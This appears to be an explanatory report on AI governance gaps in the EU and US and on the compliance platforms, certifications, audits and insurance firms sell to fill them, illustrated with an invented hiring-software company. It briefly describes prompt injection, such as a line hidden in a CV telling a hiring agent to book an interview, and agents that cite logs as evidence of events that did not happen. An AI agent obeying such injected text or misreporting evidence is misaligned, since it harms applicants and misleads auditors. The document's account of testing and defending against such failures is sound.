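# AI compliance services and developers' safety frameworks as substitutes for public rules

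## Which public rules and guidance for AI are missing?

AI governance consists of the rules, checks and institutions that steer how companies build and use artificial intelligence. The public part includes laws, official standards and instructions from regulators, which set out what companies must do and how to show that they have done it. The private part consists of rules that companies write for themselves and services that they buy from one another, and it has grown partly because the public part has gaps. The European Union has a comprehensive AI law, but much of the detail that companies need to follow it is late. In the United States, a federal agency has published detailed advice, but Congress has passed no general AI law.

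### Laws, standards and guidance

A law creates duties, and an authority or a court can punish a company that ignores them. A technical standard, written by a committee of experts, sets out how to do something, such as how to test a system's accuracy or what to record in its logs. Companies normally follow standards by choice. Guidance is a regulator's explanation of how it reads the law. It gives a company a fair idea of how the regulator will treat it, but it does not bind the courts.

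The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies in all 27 member states, classifies software for ranking job applicants as "high-risk", along with systems for credit scoring and policing. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and design the product so that people can effectively oversee it. The Act is much less specific about what counts as effective oversight. It may be enough that a recruiter can overrule the ranking, or the recruiter may also need to see the reasons for it or have time to look at the candidates near the bottom. Two careful engineers could read the same article and build different products. "The legislative text is very broad and defines the outcomes," the lawyer Andreas Splittgerber told TechTarget in *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026), adding that the standards are meant to give companies a clear list of steps.

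Lawmakers intended this division of labour. Since 1985 EU product law has mostly fixed the essential requirements and left technical detail to standards bodies, which can revise a standard more easily than a parliament can amend a law. The arrangement works well once the standards exist. Until then, a company knows only the required outcomes and bears the risk of misreading them. It may be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover if it does too little, or spend more than its rivals if it does too much.

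In the EU, one kind of standard removes much of that uncertainty. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover a particular legal requirement. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts the text with experts from industry, universities and civil society, while Commission officials observe. The Commission then reviews the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From that day, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the matching requirement. The Commission describes this "presumption of conformity" as a shift in the burden of proof, because the authority now has to disprove conformity.

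No other document has this effect. A company can, for instance, obtain a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems. The Commission judged that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management that the Act requires, and asked for a new European standard instead. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a co-founder of the AI governance firm Trustible, told TechTarget that companies often take such a certificate as proof that they comply with the Act. Trustible sells help with this problem, but the Commission's judgment supports the point that the certificate is not proof.

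### Europe's late instructions

| What companies were waiting for | First date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | One in force, the others in draft |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Draft of 19 May 2026, no final version |
| High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
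| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission requested the AI Act standards in May 2023, covering ten areas that include risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). That October, the two bodies adopted emergency measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they had a small group finish six of the most delayed drafts and allowed a draft to skip its formal vote if it did well in public consultation.

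One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026. Following it had no legal effect under the EU AI Act until 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert). The standard covers how a provider (the Act's word for a company that puts an AI system on the market) handles governance, documentation and control of a system over its whole life cycle. A provider that follows it is now presumed to comply with one article of the Act, Article 17. Providers still have no equivalent standard for how accurate a ranking tool should be or what a recruiter must be able to see.

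The number of published documents can be misleading. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, lists 18 published standards and 35 in development by JTC 21 as of July 2026. But apart from EN 18286, the main published items are technical reports on subjects such as environmental sustainability and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists. Those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and dataset quality are all listed as drafts. In late October the Parliament's researchers still counted only one harmonised standard for the Act.

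How committees write these standards has become an issue because a cited standard has nearly the force of law. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration in EU institutions, pressed the Commission to be more open about the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

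Standards cover how to comply, but a company also has to know whether the high-risk duties apply to it. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on this by 2 February 2026, six months before the duties were to start. The Commission missed the date and released a draft on 19 May. Under the draft, a system can be high-risk even if a human takes the final decision. A clause in the terms of use that rules out high-risk uses does not help a provider whose marketing promotes them. When a hiring tool points a recruiter to relevant data, this may count as a merely preparatory task, which the Act exempts, but recommending or evaluating a particular candidate does not, according to Mondaq (2026), a site that carries law firms' briefings.

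Another open question is whether the institution that administers a case or the tribunal that decides it is responsible when arbitrators use AI to help decide the dispute. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* recounts that sixteen of the world's leading arbitration institutions wrote to the Commission in July to object that the draft might put duties on the wrong parties. The consultation closed on 23 July. As of 20 November, the Commission had still not adopted the final text, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

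By then the EU had postponed the duties themselves. Duball (2026) reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The postponement entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. The legislators explained in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that the standards and guidance were late, that member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification.

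The new dates are fixed, even if the standards are late. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry for the draft, gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date of the risk-management standard, on which much of the rest depends. EN 18286 took three months to get from adoption to the Official Journal. At the same pace, the risk-management standard would gain legal effect around the beginning of July 2027, five months before the duties for hiring tools start. Five months is a tight schedule for a company that has to redesign a product, and the estimate assumes no further delay from committees that have missed every date so far. The Omnibus also sets late dates for some of the Commission's own help, such as a template for monitoring systems after sale, which is due by 2 September 2027.

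If the standards are delayed again, the Act allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications", which are its own binding technical requirements. The Commission has also been preparing non-binding guidelines for companies to use in the meantime, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

The postponement will also have effects that outlast it, because the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A ranking tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the rules for years if its maker doesn't significantly change its design. Only systems meant for public authorities face a final deadline, in August 2030.

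The rest of the Act has taken effect sooner. Its bans on practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work have applied since February 2025. Duties for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, followed in August 2025, and rules on disclosing AI-generated content in August 2026. But the Commission adopted its 51 pages of guidance on disclosure on 20 July, only thirteen days before those rules took effect.

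### Advice without duties in the United States

The US Congress has passed no general statute on AI. Older laws on discrimination, consumer protection and product liability still apply when a company uses AI, but they set no duties specific to it, such as testing a system before sale or keeping logs.

The federal government does offer good advice. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency for measurement and technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework sets out four functions for an organisation: *govern* (decide who answers for AI risks), *map* (work out where a system will operate and whom it could harm), *measure* (test and track those risks) and *manage* (decide what to do about them). A 2024 companion document applies the framework to generative AI. Both documents are voluntary. NIST does not inspect anyone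 or issue certificates, and following the framework brings no general presumption that a company has obeyed the law. NIST also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is tolerable.

Presidents have tried to steer AI by executive order, which the next president can revoke. Joe Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, and Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. Trump's December 2025 order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Another order followed in June 2026. An executive order is an instruction to the federal government, and it can put duties on private companies only where a statute already gives the president that power.

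Some states and cities have their own rules. Colorado passed the first broad state law on automated decisions in 2024, covering jobs, loans and housing. In August 2025, before any company had to comply, it delayed the law's start date. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring. California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions that businesses must follow from January 2027. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. A company that hires nationwide therefore faces different duties, definitions and dates in different places, and many states have no rules specific to AI.

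### Three kinds of gap

People who complain that AI is unregulated sometimes mean that no rule exists. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a chain of sandwich shops, which must obey laws on hygiene and allergen labelling and can expect unannounced inspections, while the AI system that screens its job applicants is under no equivalent regime. The comparison overstates the gap a little, because discrimination and data protection law do cover the treatment of applicants. But those laws mostly apply after someone has complained, and nobody has to examine the software first.

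Sometimes a rule exists without guidance on how to meet it. From December 2027, the AI Act will require the maker of that screening system to satisfy itself that the risk remaining after all its precautions is acceptable. The risk-management standard ought to explain how much risk is acceptable, but *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, summarizes a draft that requires providers to set their own criteria and "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The standard will therefore only partly close this gap, because it will give companies a procedure but leave them to decide how much risk is acceptable.

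Sometimes a rule exists without a body to enforce it. The Act's bans had been law for a year when Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026) reported that several member states had yet to name the bodies that would enforce the Act. In those countries, an employee whose company used a banned emotion-recognition tool had legal protection but no designated AI authority to complain to. This gap can close quickly once a government acts. Germany has now given the job to its Federal Network Agency, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

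Private firms have moved into all three gaps, mainly through compliance services and safety frameworks. Compliance services are the software, testing, advice, certification or audits that vendors sell to help firms meet AI rules and prove that they have done so. They mostly address rules that come without instructions, and lawyers now treat them as a normal part of compliance. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, a guide for corporate leaders, ends by introducing technology platforms that can help. A safety framework is a policy in which a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) sets out how it will find and handle catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Developers first wrote these frameworks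 where no rule existed, as promises they could change themselves. Governments have since started to build on them, through laws in California, New York and Illinois and an EU Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that, under the Code, a developer's framework must also describe who inside the company is responsible for which part of the risk.

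## What do AI compliance companies sell?

AI compliance companies sell the work needed to meet a legal duty and prove that it has been met. The steps follow much the same order whoever does them. Pellworth, an invented example, has 200 employees and makes software that ranks job applicants' CVs so that recruiters read the most promising first. Its customers are employers in Ireland and New York City. When the EU's high-risk duties start in December 2027, Pellworth will be the provider of a high-risk system. New York City's hiring law already applies to the customers that use the software there.

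### From a list of systems to an audit

Pellworth's managers know about the ranking model, but they may not know that the support team pastes customers' emails into a chatbot, or that a supplier has switched on an AI note-taker in the meeting software. So the work starts with a search. A governance platform, which is software that tracks a company's AI and the rules that apply to it, searches login records, software purchases and code, and managers add what it misses. The result is an *AI inventory*, a register of every system with its owner, supplier, purpose and data. *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), by Gartner, a firm that advises companies on buying technology, treats this register as the foundation of such a platform. Suppose that Pellworth's inventory has 23 entries.

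Pellworth then sorts the 23 systems by risk. It enters what each one decides, about whom and in which countries, and the platform suggests a category. The invoice-reading software has no special duties under the AI Act. The chatbot on Pellworth's website must make clear to visitors that they are dealing with a machine. The ranking tool is high-risk, because it recommends candidates. Each answer and the reason for it go into a *risk classification record*. With this record, if the Commission's final guidelines change how systems are classified, Pellworth can find the affected systems and show an authority why it had decided as it did. For the ranking tool, Pellworth also writes an *impact assessment*, which describes how a bad ranking could harm applicants.

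Several sets of rules now apply to the same tool, and they overlap. If Pellworth wrote a separate procedure for each, it would do much of the work two or three times. The platform instead keeps one list of *controls*, the specific things that Pellworth does to reduce a risk, and links each control to every rule that it helps to meet. The document that comes out is a *control matrix*. Four of its rows might look like this:

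| Pellworth's control | EU AI Act | New York City's hiring law | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare results by sex and ethnicity | Part of the duty to check data for bias | Yearly audit by an independent auditor | Part of the risk assessment |
| Let recruiters overrule the ranking | Duty, with the detail still in draft | No duty | Optional control |
| Log every ranking | Duty | No duty | Optional control |
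| Tell applicants that software ranks them | Employer's duty | Employer's duty, ten business days ahead | Optional control |

The matrix saves work, but a link between a control and a rule does not prove that the control satisfies the rule. Pellworth's own bias test, for example, cannot replace New York City's independent audit. The human oversight entry in the EU column rests on a standard that the committees have not finished. A green tick there would reflect the software maker's reading of the Act, and an authority may read the Act differently.

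An auditor will also want to see that the controls operate. For the second row, Pellworth needs records of recruiters overruling the tool, and for the third it needs the logs. Compliance software connects to the systems that hold these records, copies the records at set times and warns the responsible employee when one is missing. It puts the copies in an *evidence file*, with a date and an owner for each item. Pellworth also uses this file to prepare the technical documentation that the AI Act requires.

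Risk teams have traditionally gathered much of this material through questionnaires. HelmGuard, a London startup, uses AI agents that read a company's systems directly and attach citations and a trace of their reasoning, according to Tech.eu's *HelmGuard raises $7.3M to move compliance beyond paperwork* (2026). Someone still has to check the citations, because an agent can misread a log and cite it as evidence of something that didn't happen.

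Testing can reveal problems that no document records. Pellworth's main worry is that the tool favours one group of applicants. The usual measure of this is the *impact ratio*, which is the share of a group that the tool puts forward divided by the share for the group that does best. If the tool puts forward 120 of 400 men (30%) and 63 of 300 women (21%), the women's ratio is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination.

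Pellworth's engineers find that the cause is the model marking down CVs with gaps between jobs, which penalises people who have taken time off to raise children. After they remove that signal, the tool puts forward 81 women (27%) and the ratio rises to 0.90. The *test report* records both results, the change and the data behind them. It should also state the limits of the numbers. For a customer with only 40 male and 30 female applicants, a difference in selection rates as large as the first one could easily be due to chance. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picked the best people in either group.

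A test measures the tool only as it was that day. The ratio may fall again if Pellworth releases a new version in the spring, or if a customer starts using the tool for warehouse jobs instead of office jobs. Monitoring software recalculates the ratio every week and sends an alert when it falls below a limit Pellworth has set. Some products can also intervene while a system is running, for instance by blocking an answer that contains personal data. Pellworth keeps a *monitoring log* of each alert and how it responded. Gartner argues that checks at a single point in time are no longer enough, and HelmGuard co-founder Jack Miller also argues for continuous assessment. Companies that sell subscriptions benefit from this argument, but it has some force because a new release could change the ratio.

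Shortly before an audit, an adviser compares the evidence file with the control matrix and writes a *gap report* on what an auditor would find missing. Pellworth then fixes the gaps. Under the AI Act, makers of hiring tools assess their own conformity and sign an *EU declaration of conformity*, so Pellworth doesn't need an outside examiner. In New York City, employers must arrange the independent bias audit and publish a summary, and they will probably expect Pellworth to help. Any further certificate is optional for Pellworth.

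### ISO/IEC 42001, a certificate for the management system

Pellworth is most likely to seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the international bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation decides how to build and use AI and manages the risks and opportunities (ISO/IEC, 2023). The organisation chooses from a list of controls in an annex, based on its risk and impact assessments, and explains its choices in a *statement of applicability*.

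An auditor therefore examines how Pellworth manages its ranking tool. The auditor can ask whether Pellworth tests for bias, who sees the results and how the company responds to bad ones. But the standard sets no minimum impact ratio. A company could hold the certificate while its tool scored 0.75 if it had found and recorded the problem and followed its own procedure for dealing with it. The company also defines which of its activities the certificate covers, so a customer needs to check that the scope includes the product it is buying.

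Jenelle Tamura, an auditor at the US certification firm Schellman, describes the process in Tamura (2025), *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The audit has two stages:

- In Stage 1, which takes one or two days, auditors read the documents: the scope, the policies, the methods for assessing risk and impact, and the statement of applicability. They check that the system's design meets the standard and point out weaknesses that the company should fix.
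- Stage 2 usually follows 4 to 12 weeks later and takes three to nine days or more. Auditors now check that the system works in practice. They interview the people responsible for each control and look at monitoring records, internal audits and corrections. If more than six months have passed since Stage 1, the company may have to repeat it.

The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return each year for a shorter surveillance audit of two to five days or more, often checking only a sample of the controls. With two such visits, a small company might see its auditors for as little as eight days in three years. That is enough time to check whether the routines exist and people follow them, but it leaves little time to examine a model, and the standard does not require auditors to run their own tests on one.

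ISO and IEC write the standard but leave certification to companies such as Schellman and BSI, the British standards body. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. These include the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) in Britain and the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA) in the Netherlands.

ANAB's programme description, *ISO/IEC 42001*, lists two main standards that a certifier must meet. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of any management system, bars a certifier from advising a client on the system it certifies, so a company that hires a consultant to prepare must use a different firm for the audit. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements specific to AI audits (ISO/IEC 2025).

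Certifiers began offering certificates before any of them was accredited. In 2025 UKAS named seven certifiers that were close to completing its accreditation process, with 12 more behind them. BSI was the first to finish, and by March 2026 it held accreditation from all three bodies, according to BSI (2026). An earlier announcement, *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, warns of a "wild west" of unaccredited AI audit providers. BSI profits from that warning, but it is fair, because the standard doesn't prevent unaccredited firms from auditing companies and selling them certificates.

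An accredited certificate does not establish compliance with the AI Act either. Even DQS, which certifies organisations to the standard, writes that ISO/IEC 42001 "does not by itself confer compliance". Pellworth can reuse much of its ISO paperwork, but it will still have to meet EN 18286 to gain a presumption of conformity.

### Certifying and insuring AI agents

Suppose Pellworth adds an assistant that emails promising applicants, answers their questions and books interviews. The assistant is an *AI agent*, a system that takes actions to pursue a goal rather than only producing text or scores. An applicant could hide a line in a CV telling the assistant to book an interview regardless of the ranking, a trick known as *prompt injection*. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check whether Pellworth has a process for managing such risks, but would not test the assistant by sending it a few thousand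 doctored CVs.

AIUC-1, a private standard, covers this kind of testing. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that AIUC's co-founders include Rune Kvist, an early employee of Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

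Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). The company chooses which agent to submit, and AIUC's staff collect the company's policies and technical documents, identify gaps and help to close them. AIUC then attacks the agent with about 5,000 simulated cases, based on real incidents, to see whether it invents facts, leaks data, obeys injected instructions or uses a tool without permission. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* explains that AI runs and analyses these tests, but people make the final check. An outside auditor then reviews the evidence, which Sensiba, one of the audit firms, says includes the agent's production code, configuration and logs. AIUC issues the certificate, repeats its technical tests every quarter and requires a new audit every year.

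The certificate also affects insurance. AIUC offers liability cover to companies that sell agents and to their customers, and its cost and availability depend on the audit results, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). Kvist compares this to the discounts that drivers get for airbags. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, took out the first policy in February 2026. The policy lets a business insure against losses such as those caused when an agent tells a customer something false, an example given in AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026).

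An insurer needs more than test results to price a policy. It must estimate how often something will go wrong and what each failure will cost. If Pellworth's assistant deals with 100,000 applicants a year, wrongly rejects one in 10,000 and causes a loss of $2,000 each time, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. Simulated attacks give some idea of how easily the assistant fails, but they don't measure how often it fails in daily use, because attackers try harder than ordinary applicants to make it fail. The cost of a failure depends on claims and court decisions, and there have been few of either involving agents. Harbor, a startup in San Francisco, examines each agent's design, permissions and past decisions against a list of 45 risks, according to Exame's *Startup capta US$ 10 milhões para monitorar agentes de IA* (2026). Its software also blocks actions that break the customer's rules, which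 lowers the risk that Harbor then insures.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser criticizes AIUC for writing the standard, running the tests, issuing the certificates and selling the insurance that the certificates make possible. AIUC also accredits the auditors itself, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 relies on bodies such as UKAS. The company seeking a certificate chooses its own auditor and, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", decides what to submit. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings were too generous.

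AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents caused damage. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. Its announcement about ElevenLabs describes "leading insurers" as offering the policy. If those insurers carry most of the risk, a lax certificate would damage AIUC's reputation with them before it cost AIUC much in claims, which is still an incentive but a slower one. Zeltser still regards the certificate as useful evidence, and advises buyers to ask which agent, tools and model version the audit covered and to request the latest quarterly results.

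Armilla AI also arranges cover for AI losses, through the Lloyd's of London market, and raised its limit to $25 million per organisation in January 2026. According to Armilla AI (2026), the cover includes losses from false output, agents' mistakes and leaked data, the cost of defending an investigation under the AI Act, and fines where the law allows insurance for them. Each policy comes with a certification of the customer's AI system. In February the insurer Chaucer combined this cover with its own policy for cyberattacks and technology failures. *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (2026) describes rules, agreed in advance, that decide which policy pays when a loss has several causes.

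The demand for separate cover comes partly from uncertainty about ordinary policies. Many business policies neither include nor exclude AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent, according to an AIUC report that researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped to write. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. AIUC and Armilla do gain from alarm, but the losses are real. A judge made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies.

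### The suppliers and their customers

Specialists such as Credo AI and Holistic AI, and large technology companies such as IBM, sell the platforms that build inventories and control matrices. Vanta and Drata came to AI from security compliance. They built their businesses on software that collects evidence for SOC 2, a report in which an auditor describes how a software company protects its customers' data. When they add an AI standard, they can link its rules to evidence they already hold. Drata added AIUC-1 in July 2026, according to its *New Framework Support* (2026).

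A newer group of companies sells control over AI while it runs. Geordie AI, for instance, wants to be "air traffic control" for a company's agents (Kahn 2026, *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be 'air traffic control'*).

Testing firms look for weaknesses in AI systems before they go into use. Promptfoo sells software that attacks a customer's AI to find such weaknesses. Vals tests models on tasks from law, finance and programming, and keeps the questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. Developers pay for the tests, an arrangement that co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares to students paying to sit a college entrance exam, according to Inc. Russia. Businesses also use the results to choose between models.

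Pellworth could buy from four or five of these suppliers at once. It might keep its inventory on a governance platform, collect evidence with Vanta, hire a testing firm and pay BSI or Schellman for an audit. Both certifiers now offer AIUC-1 audits as well as ISO/IEC 42001 audits. A large company will probably add these products to several compliance tools it already uses, since Gartner expects big enterprises to run ten tools for governance, risk and compliance by 2028, up from eight in 2025.

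Most of Pellworth's legal duties are still a year away, and many companies have none. Such companies buy compliance services mainly to satisfy customers. A bank that wants to use Pellworth's software will send a questionnaire about security, and now probably one about AI. Pellworth can answer each questionnaire separately or send the same certificate to every customer. Schellman names pressure from customers and purchasing departments as one reason to seek AIUC-1. Drata describes sales that slow down because sellers of agents cannot easily prove that their products are safe. Goldman gives the earlier example of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which customers hesitated over at its launch because of intellectual property risks. Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive at the time, later led the first investment in AIUC.

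Most of these accounts come from companies that sell proof of compliance, but buying patterns support them. BDO, an accounting and advisory firm that offers help with ISO/IEC 42001, notes in *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* that formal certification is less common among companies that use AI only internally. Those companies run many of the same risks, but they have no customers asking for a certificate.

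Large buyers can spread certification along a supply chain. Microsoft, Anthropic and the consulting firm BCG have sought ISO/IEC 42001 certification and are pressing their suppliers to do the same, according to Asplund (2026), in *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*. Asplund linked this demand to the AI Act taking full effect in August 2026, but that was postponed. If pressure from customers is the main cause of demand, the postponement should slow sales less than that link suggests.

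Contracts give companies another good reason to ask for tests or insurance before signing up for an AI agent. Harbor's co-founder Jesús Santos told Exame that suppliers of agents often limit their liability to the value of 12 months of the contract, so the company using the agent bears any losses above that.

### The size of the market

Published figures for this market differ because they measure different things. Gartner forecasts customer spending. New Market Pitch, which sells market research to investors, has published two totals for investment in startups, one in *AI Governance Startup Funding 2025-2026* and the other in *All the fundraising deals in the AI governance market*. Asplund, an analyst at the research firm Sacra, estimates one company's revenue.

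| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $492 million (Gartner) | Customers' spending on AI governance | 2026, forecast |
| $479.0 million (New Market Pitch) | 25 investments in 23 startups that do almost nothing but AI governance | July 2025 to early June 2026 |
| $176.75 million (New Market Pitch) | 14 investments in startups, from a shorter list | January 2025 to March 2026 |
| $300 million (Asplund) | Vanta's yearly subscription revenue from all its products | April 2026, estimate |

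Gartner expects spending to pass $1 billion by 2030, which implies growth of about 19% a year. By Asplund's estimate, Vanta alone grew by 69% in the year to April 2026 and already earns more than half of Gartner's figure for the whole AI category. Much of what companies pay for compliance with AI rules may therefore go to security-compliance firms, which sell AI standards as one item among many.

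The two funding totals come from the same publisher and use similar definitions of the market, but one is 2.7 times the other. The different periods they cover explain little of the gap. In the nine months that both lists cover, July 2025 to March 2026, the longer list adds up to about $410 million and the shorter one to about $144 million. The longer list includes all nine investments on the shorter one. Three companies that appear only on the longer list account for $190 million of the $266 million difference. Noma Security ($100 million) and WitnessAI ($58 million) sell security for AI systems, and Delve ($32 million) automates compliance work. The total investment in AI governance therefore depends largely on whether controlling an AI system while it runs counts as governance or as security.

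On the longer list, firms that enforce rules on running systems made up 28% of the deals and received 45% of the money. Firms that mainly test systems or produce evidence made up 20% of the deals and received less than 10% of the money. Because of this difference in funding, Pellworth's monitoring tools are likely to improve faster than its paperwork tools.

Since both lists ended, AIUC has raised $40 million, in a round that Neely (2026) discussed in September in *AIUC $40m*. Vals has also raised $40 million, HelmGuard $7.3 million and Harbor $10 million. These sums reflect investors' expectations and are poor evidence of what customers buy. The typical investment on the longer list is $15 million, the size that a young software company raises before it has many customers.

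Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms on 16 June 2026. Magic Quadrants are charts that place suppliers by the strength of their plans and their ability to carry them out, and many large companies use them to draw up shortlists. IBM's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026* and Truyo (2026) each announced a place among the "Leaders". Holistic AI was a "Challenger", a group rated below the Leaders on the ability to shape the market. According to Holistic AI, it had the highest score for risk and compliance among 13 suppliers in a companion report, 3.90 out of 5. According to Trustible (2026), which received an honourable mention, Gartner defines the platforms as tools for ensuring that organisations comply with their own policies on responsible AI, so a high place on the chart does not show that a platform interprets the law correctly.

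Gartner also expects suppliers to merge as buyers become clearer about what they need. In September 2025, for example, the security company F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI, which makes filters and attack tests for AI and had raised money only a few months before. A merger can rescue a startup that is short of money, but Gartner warns that the combined product may no longer suit its users. For Pellworth, the practical risk is losing its records. Its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years and the AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten, so it needs to be able to export its evidence file if the platform closes or is sold.

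## Do compliance services change how companies use AI?

Job applicants gain nothing from Pellworth's evidence file unless it leads to a better ranking tool. A compliance service can produce a document, such as a published bias audit. It can change a practice, as when Pellworth's engineers stopped the model marking down CVs with gaps. It can also reduce harm, which here would mean fewer qualified parents missing out on interviews because of the software. Documents are easy to count, but changes in practice mostly happen out of public view. To measure any reduction in harm, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened to applicants without the service.

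The most detailed evidence on compliance services comes from New York City. The city's hiring law, Local Law 144, requires employers to buy an independent bias audit and publish a summary of the results, so researchers can examine what employers bought.

### How an employer can decide that the law doesn't apply

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since 5 July 2023. Auditors calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 complies with the law and may keep using the audited tool, although it could still face a claim under other discrimination laws. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

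New York City's AI hiring law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test under the city's rules if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people had reached.

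Suppose two employers in New York buy Pellworth's ranking tool. One interviews the 20 top-ranked applicants, so it needs an audit. The other tells its recruiters to treat the ranking as one of four equal factors, so it doesn't need one. If the software marks down mothers, it does so at both companies. The first employer could avoid the law by rewriting its instructions to recruiters, without changing the software.

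*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reviews the 46 public comments on the city's final draft rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to delete the "substantially assist" test, arguing that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters asked the city to keep the test, and it did. Each employer now judges whether its own tool is covered, and an applicant who disagrees has no formal way to challenge that judgment.

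### Few employers have published an audit

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers for a bias audit or the notice that employers must give candidates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices after checking the students' results and writing to the employers. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

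The 95% of employers for which the students found no audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have published the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Most of the sampled firms recruit Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for shops or warehouses.

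Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to post the results. The legal risks help explain this. A full year of daily violations would cost at most $547,500 in fines, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Publishing a ratio below 0.80 gives plaintiffs evidence for such a case. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.80 for two groups and took it down before the students started.

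The published audits are probably the more favorable ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.80, but people in the audit industry said in interviews that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that.

### What the audits contain

In a second, longer search, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025, *Auditing the Audits*) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published a report.

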